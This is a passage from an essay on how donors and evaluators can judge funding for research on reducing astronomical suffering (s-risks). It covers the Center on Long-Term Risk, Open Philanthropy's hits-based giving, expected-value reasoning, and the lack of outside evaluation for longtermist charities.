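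When Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007, he was close to refusing to fund work that lacked evidence. He recalls in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016) that he thought nobody's unaided reasoning was very reliable, and that people mostly arrive at good ideas by repeatedly acting, watching what happens and correcting themselves. The philosopher David Thorstad has a similar objection to longtermism today. In Pierson and Gibert's podcast episode *#18 David Thorstad*, he praised effective altruism's work on poverty and disease and described the turn to longtermism as a move to something "less impactful and less supported by evidence". In the EA Forum discussion *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?*, one donor gave the lack of such an evaluator as one of several reasons for not moving any donations to longtermist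 causes. None of them was talking about s-risks in particular, but someone who won't fund work on AI takeover for lack of evidence is unlikely to fund work on suffering in other galaxies.

CLR treats ignorance as a reason to do research, and Hilton of 80,000 Hours also thinks it's reasonable for the field to focus on understanding the problem. Money alone doesn't always produce this research. In 2019 the Effective Altruism Foundation's fund for outside projects made six grants totaling $221,306 and had another $600,000 it hadn't managed to give away, partly because the foundation couldn't hire someone to help choose grants.

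Open Philanthropy and, in practice, most other funders of longtermist work judge the people doing it. One commenter in the same forum discussion thought the best anyone could do was assess people's track records and the quality of their reasoning, and that this is essentially what grantmakers mean by "just trust us".

Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report*, took much the same approach when he reviewed Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, which pays for work on global catastrophic risks, for Giving What We Can. He found few feedback loops and no widely agreed metrics, and noted that experts often disagree about whether a grant does good or harm. He still recommended the fund, largely because Longview had a wide network of advisers, asked sensible questions about each grant and seemed to follow its own procedures. His team had about ten researcher-days for the review. They saw only one grant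 that Longview had investigated thoroughly and then rejected, so they had little evidence of how well it rejects bad ideas. Townsend also disclosed a conflict of interest, which was that Giving What We Can had started the fund.

### Why a funder that tolerates weak evidence had doubts

By 2016 Karnofsky had become much less strict about requiring feedback. He had studied the history of philanthropy, beginning with a scan of 100 claimed successes, and found more impressive ones than he expected, many with little of the feedback he had thought essential. Research institutions such as Bell Labs and Xerox PARC had produced great value with little competition or accountability. He was also struck by how many of the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's conclusions, including support for women's equality and opposition to slavery, look right two centuries later, although Bentham reached them by fairly simple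 logic.

Karnofsky had moderated his view, but he still wanted people to be more careful when they couldn't get feedback, and he thought much of the effective altruism community gave feedback too little weight. He considered it unwise to back an idea just because it seems logical and has no obvious flaws.

His examples are also only partly relevant to s-risks. The people who funded Bell Labs may have had little feedback at the time, but anyone can now see the results. This is good evidence that funders can succeed without frequent feedback, but much weaker evidence that they can prevent something when nobody will ever see the result.

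Open Philanthropy calls its approach hits-based giving. It wrote in 2016 that it was open to work that was more than 90% likely to fail, as long as a success would do enough good. It would value a grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths at least as highly as one that was certain to prevent 500. It doesn't require strong evidence in advance, partly because such evidence tends to exist only where other funders have already spent a lot of money. One of its models is the Rockefeller Foundation's support for agricultural research, which helped start the Green Revolution and may have saved over a billion people from starvation.

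By this standard, EAF's lack of results should not have been an obstacle, and there is no sign that it was. Open Philanthropy explained its ambivalence about EAF by citing the danger of careless communication, and did not mention the missing evidence. A funder that practices hits-based giving can accept a project that will probably achieve nothing much more readily than it can accept one that might do harm. Open Philanthropy therefore looks at how much good a project would do in the best plausible case and how much damage it would do in the worst.

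Trust is probably another part of the explanation. A funder that doesn't ask for evidence has to rely on the grantee's judgement, and Open Philanthropy's ideal was to find strong leaders and give them money with few or no conditions. Karnofsky thought that one of the best things a philanthropist could do was support communities that "deeply share" the philanthropist's values and goals. Beckstead, who later investigated the EAF grant, led this kind of giving. EAF only partly shared Open Philanthropy's goals, and the grant was rather guarded for a hits-based funder, since a major purpose of it was to change EAF's approach.

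Hits-based giving also explains why the public case for the grant is so short. Open Philanthropy's staff usually recommended a grant in an internal document, and other staff later wrote the public version. Open Philanthropy kept the documents separate so that nobody would reject a good grant because it was hard to defend in public. The internal case for funding EAF may have been much longer than two paragraphs.

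Hits-based giving works less well for s-risks than for venture capital, which partly inspired it. Jack Lewars (2026), who advises major donors, points out that someone who makes five grants, each with a 4% chance of a big success, has an 82% chance of having no big successes. A donor who only cares about s-risks can hardly avoid this problem by funding many organisations, because two organisations do most of the work. Investors also learn which companies have failed and stop funding them, whereas a donor to s-risk research may never find out whether a grant succeeded.

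### What the research would have to achieve

Suppose a $1 million research grant has some chance of finding an intervention worth $100 million, after subtracting the cost of carrying it out. For the expected benefit to exceed the grant, a funder has to believe that chance is greater than 1%.

| Chance of finding the intervention | Average benefit | Average gain or loss after the grant |
|---|---|---|
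| 5% | $5 million | +$4 million |
| 1% | $1 million | $0 |
| 0.5% | $0.5 million | −$0.5 million |

The grant is an excellent use of money if its chance of success is 5% and a waste if it is 0.5%, though a hits-based funder could accept the risk of failure in either case. Nobody has measured this probability for s-risk research, and it's hard to see how anyone could, since there are no past successes to count.

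Failures provide little evidence either. Suppose an evaluator thinks the true chance of success per million dollars is equally likely to be 5% or 0.5%. The average is 2.75%, so the grant is worth making, with an average gain of $1.75 million. Researchers then spend $10 million, over three years of spending at the Center on Long-Term Risk's budgeted rate for 2022, and find nothing. This would happen about 60% of the time if the higher figure were right and about 95% of the time if the lower one were. The evaluator should therefore reduce the probability of the higher figure from 50% to about 39%. The average chance of success is now about 2.2%, so the next million still looks worthwhile, and an optimist could reasonably keep funding the work for a long time.

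The $100 million is also a guess. At $1 billion, even a 0.5% chance would give an average gain of $4 million, and s-risks are so large that someone could easily choose a much bigger number. Karnofsky had encountered this reasoning among supporters of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the danger that AI will destroy humanity. Some of them argued that the stakes were high enough to put MIRI ahead of every other charity, however tiny its odds of succeeding. He rejected the argument, and MIRI also opposed arguments of this type.

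The calculation also assumes that research can't do harm. If the grant has a 5% chance of finding a good intervention and a 4% chance of persuading people to adopt a bad one that does $100 million of damage, its average gain falls to zero. CLR's research on how its projects could backfire is partly a way to reduce the chance of such harm.

An outside review could be worth paying for. If a reviewer could tell the evaluator whether 5% or 0.5% was right, the evaluator would make the grant only in the first case, and the average gain would rise from $1.75 million to $2 million. The evaluator should therefore be willing to pay up to $250,000 for the review, though it is worth that much only if the reviewer can tell promising research from unpromising research.

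### What performance questions and ratings can show

The Effective Altruism Foundation tracked its progress in 2019 with what it called "deliberately vague performance questions", inspired by GiveWell's self-evaluations. The four questions covered its long-term capacity, its research progress, whether its target audience had engaged with the research, and whether the organisation was healthy.

There is a good reason to keep evaluation questions vague, since a research group that promises ten papers a year may write ten easy ones instead of one important one. But vague questions also make it hard to show that a group has failed. EAF didn't say in advance what would count as insufficient progress, and it planned to have its own team answer the questions.

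The answers can still be useful when staff are candid. EAF admitted that it had produced less written research in 2019 than it had aimed to. Two years later, CLR's senior staff judged that the group was better placed than the year before on every dimension, but they also admitted that they lacked a robust way to intervene directly. The admission is more informative than the favorable judgment, because one would expect senior staff to rate their own group well, and they had no incentive to exaggerate this weakness.

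An organisation can also be well run without doing any good. Thorstad argues that because Charity Navigator rates charities without ranking causes, it is left to assess matters such as overheads, staff costs and financial transparency, and doesn't address the questions that matter most. EAF's question about organisational health has the same limitation. Donors would want to know if an organisation's accounts were a mess, but keeping them in order doesn't reduce s-risks.

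Participants in EAF's 2019 workshop for AI researchers gave the content an average score of 4.3 out of 5 and the logistics a slightly higher score. They also estimated that attending was four times as valuable as the alternative. EAF calculated this estimate as a weighted geometric mean, which reduces the influence of a few very high answers. If three people answered 1, 4 and 16, for example, their geometric mean would be 4, while the ordinary average would be 7.

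The comparison with other uses of time is much more useful than the score out of 5, because busy researchers can enjoy an event that wasn't worth attending. Taken literally, it means each of the 21 participants got ten days' worth of value from two and a half days. The workshop would have been worth about 160 more days of their usual work than it took, or roughly seven months of one person's time. This is a respectable result for a small charity, but it leaves out the organisers' time and expenses.

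The rating also measures what participants valued, which may have been meeting each other more than learning about s-risks. EAF had invited them and was asking the questions, so some were probably being polite. EAF reports that several researchers became more involved in relevant work after its workshops. This is better evidence of influence than any rating, but it doesn't show that the work will reduce s-risks.

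CLR's later ratings are even less useful to a donor. Everyone who responded to its survey of the 2021 summer fellowship was glad to have taken part and gave the top score of 5. The fellows evidently had a good summer, but uniformly perfect scores can't be used to distinguish a good programme from an outstanding one.

### Outside opinions of CLR's research

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) planned to ask outside experts to assess its research in 2021 but didn't have the capacity. In its review of that year, it acknowledged that it had no systematic evaluation of its research, "especially from external peers". It called this "not ideal" and said its unusual priorities made the problem hard to solve. A year later, CLR said it got feedback by submitting articles to journals and conferences and sending drafts to relevant researchers. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* doesn't mention any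 outside evaluation.

Journal and conference reviewers can tell whether a proof is correct or an experiment is well designed, but they don't usually ask whether the subject was the best one to study for preventing astronomical suffering. Researchers who comment on drafts may be able to answer that question, but CLR chooses these researchers and doesn't normally publish their comments.

CLR published testimonials with its 2022 appeal for donations. Lukas Finnveden, then a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, thought that CLR had chosen the most important areas for reducing future suffering and was competent at producing new knowledge about them. This was his own opinion, not Open Philanthropy's. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, was more guarded. He was glad that someone was doing CLR's job and thought it had occasionally made "small amounts" of progress that he could recognise, but he would have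 endorsed it more strongly if it had spent less effort on what he considered obvious dead ends. His testimonial is more credible than the others because charities seldom include such faint praise in their appeals.

Nuño Sempere's *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (2021) includes one of the few independent attempts to assess CLR. Sempere said he was confused about CLR, and thought a fair evaluation probably required a deep understanding of its work, which he didn't have. He wasn't enthusiastic about its research agenda. One planned topic, how several AI systems learn to interact, didn't seem particularly neglected to him, and he doubted that any government would adopt proposals such as testing politicians for psychopathy. But he valued a CLR researcher's work on when advanced AI might arrive, and thought CLR had been good at training junior researchers, including some who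 weren't especially focused on suffering.

Sempere also noted that a series of posts by CLR had attracted few comments. Karnofsky's experience with MIRI is a reason not to read too much into this. In 2012 he took the lack of support from relevant experts as a sign that they had strong arguments against MIRI. He later concluded that most of them had never thought about the subject, and that no established field had the relevant expertise. The same could be true of s-risks, though people also ignore many ideas because they are bad.

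The reception of CLR's recent experiments is the best outside evidence about the quality of its work. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic followed up the paper on emergent misalignment, which CLR had helped to write. They had no reason to favour a small charity, so they must have found the result interesting. The Cooperative AI Foundation and the Foresight Institute have also funded CLR's unpublished experiments on what makes AI systems spiteful. The Cooperative AI Foundation's grant is less independent than it looks, because CLR's staff helped to set up the foundation. None of this evidence applies to CLR's more theoretical work on bargaining, which is harder to test.

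### Why there is no longtermist GiveWell

GiveWell compares charities by estimating what each achieves per dollar. Nobody does this for longtermist charities, including the few that work on s-risks. Sempere tried evaluating about a dozen organisations, but didn't reach an estimate comparable to GiveWell's for any of them. He pointed out that longtermists hope to do more good by working where results are harder to measure, which also makes their work harder to evaluate.

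People in the forum discussion gave more practical reasons. A few large funders supply most of the money and do their own assessments. Those who could evaluate longtermist work well often prefer to make grants or work on the problems directly. Larks, who reviewed AI safety groups for years, found the work somewhat painful and never knew how many people it helped. One commenter thought people in the field were too friendly with one another to be candid.

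Another commenter suggested that evaluators do best when charities have a track record, when their activities and their field change slowly, and when good charities would otherwise lack funding. CLR has a long history but has changed its focus several times, and AI changes much faster than malaria. CLR fits the last condition better than most. The commenter thought that the top fifth of longtermist organisations would probably get funding anyway, but CLR had to cut its planned 2023 budget by 30% and its staff took voluntary pay cuts, so a good review could have made a difference to it.

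One participant still made rough estimates, measuring projects in microdooms, where one microdoom is a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of an AI catastrophe. If a campaign for a law on AI has a 4% chance of success and the law would reduce the risk by one percentage point, the campaign is worth 400 microdooms. To estimate the value of safety research, the participant assumed that 3,000 person-years of work had solved 1% of the alignment problem, and that solving all of it was half of what humanity needs. On those assumptions, one person-year of research is worth about 1.7 microdooms.

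The participant called both estimates terrible but better than nothing. The participant first put one figure at 1,000, then tripled it to 3,000 because it seemed low. Someone else asked what "half of what humanity needs" meant. The exercise would be harder still for s-risks, because nobody seems to have published a probability for a worse-than-extinction outcome, and the exercise's result might be negative.

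### Is there a double standard?

Work on preventing extinction has no outcome data either. Humanity's survival so far doesn't show that the work helps, because humanity also survived before anyone did it. Pierson and Gibert introduce their interview with an argument by MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves that reducing the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would save more lives in expectation than the best bed-net charities. Nobody could detect a change that small. An s-risk researcher might therefore object that funders who support extinction work can't fairly demand proof from CLR.

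The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't apply very well to the main evaluators, Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours, which didn't cite a lack of results as their reason for holding back. It applies better to donors who dismiss s-risk work on the grounds that nobody knows what helps, but give to AI safety without asking whether anyone knows what helps there.

Open Philanthropy's treatment of another grantee suggests that it was fairly consistent. Sempere reports that it gave the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, $55 million in 2019 and $8 million more in early 2021. The results of such work are hard to measure, and Open Philanthropy worried that the think tank might do harm by attracting AI regulation too early. It went ahead because it trusted the think tank to be cautious and communicate carefully, as it also wanted EAF to do. The difference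 in grant size is weak evidence of how much it trusted each of them, since EAF's whole budget for 2020 was under $1 million.

Numbers can make extinction work look better supported than it is. ALLFED, a charity that studies how to feed everyone after a catastrophe such as a nuclear war, used a model to estimate about a 95% chance that extra money would do more good there than in AI safety. Sempere put his own estimates into the same model and got about 50%. He still thought the case for the work was fairly solid, but the precision of the original figure came mostly from the modelers' assumptions.

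A better defence of treating the two causes differently is that some extinction work gets feedback along the way. A commenter who works on detecting new pandemics pointed out that researchers can test how well they identify known viruses in samples and improve their methods long before a catastrophic pandemic. A sceptic replied that linking a better test to a lower risk of catastrophe still requires several guesses, such as how much early detection would help. Both are right, and both points apply to CLR's experiments on language models, which provide quick feedback about today's systems but none about the far future. A donor who cares about feedback should therefore compare particular projects. CLR's experiments may provide more of it than much theoretical work on extinction.

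Another advantage of pandemic work is that ordinary pandemics kill millions of people, so preventing them is worthwhile even if they would never cause extinction. Thorstad accepts this but doubts that it makes pandemic prevention better than fighting malaria. He thinks longtermists exaggerate the value of survival by assuming that extinction risk will soon fall by orders of magnitude and stay low. If the risk were instead, say, 20% in every century, humanity would survive only four more centuries on average, and there would not be trillions of future lives to save. This would also weaken the case for s-risk work, because most kinds of astronomical suffering need a civilisation, or its machines, to last a very long time.

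Thorstad applies the same doubts to both causes. A donor who shares them would give to something like malaria prevention instead. Karnofsky considered this a "highly defensible" choice for people with very little time to investigate, even after he changed his mind about feedback.
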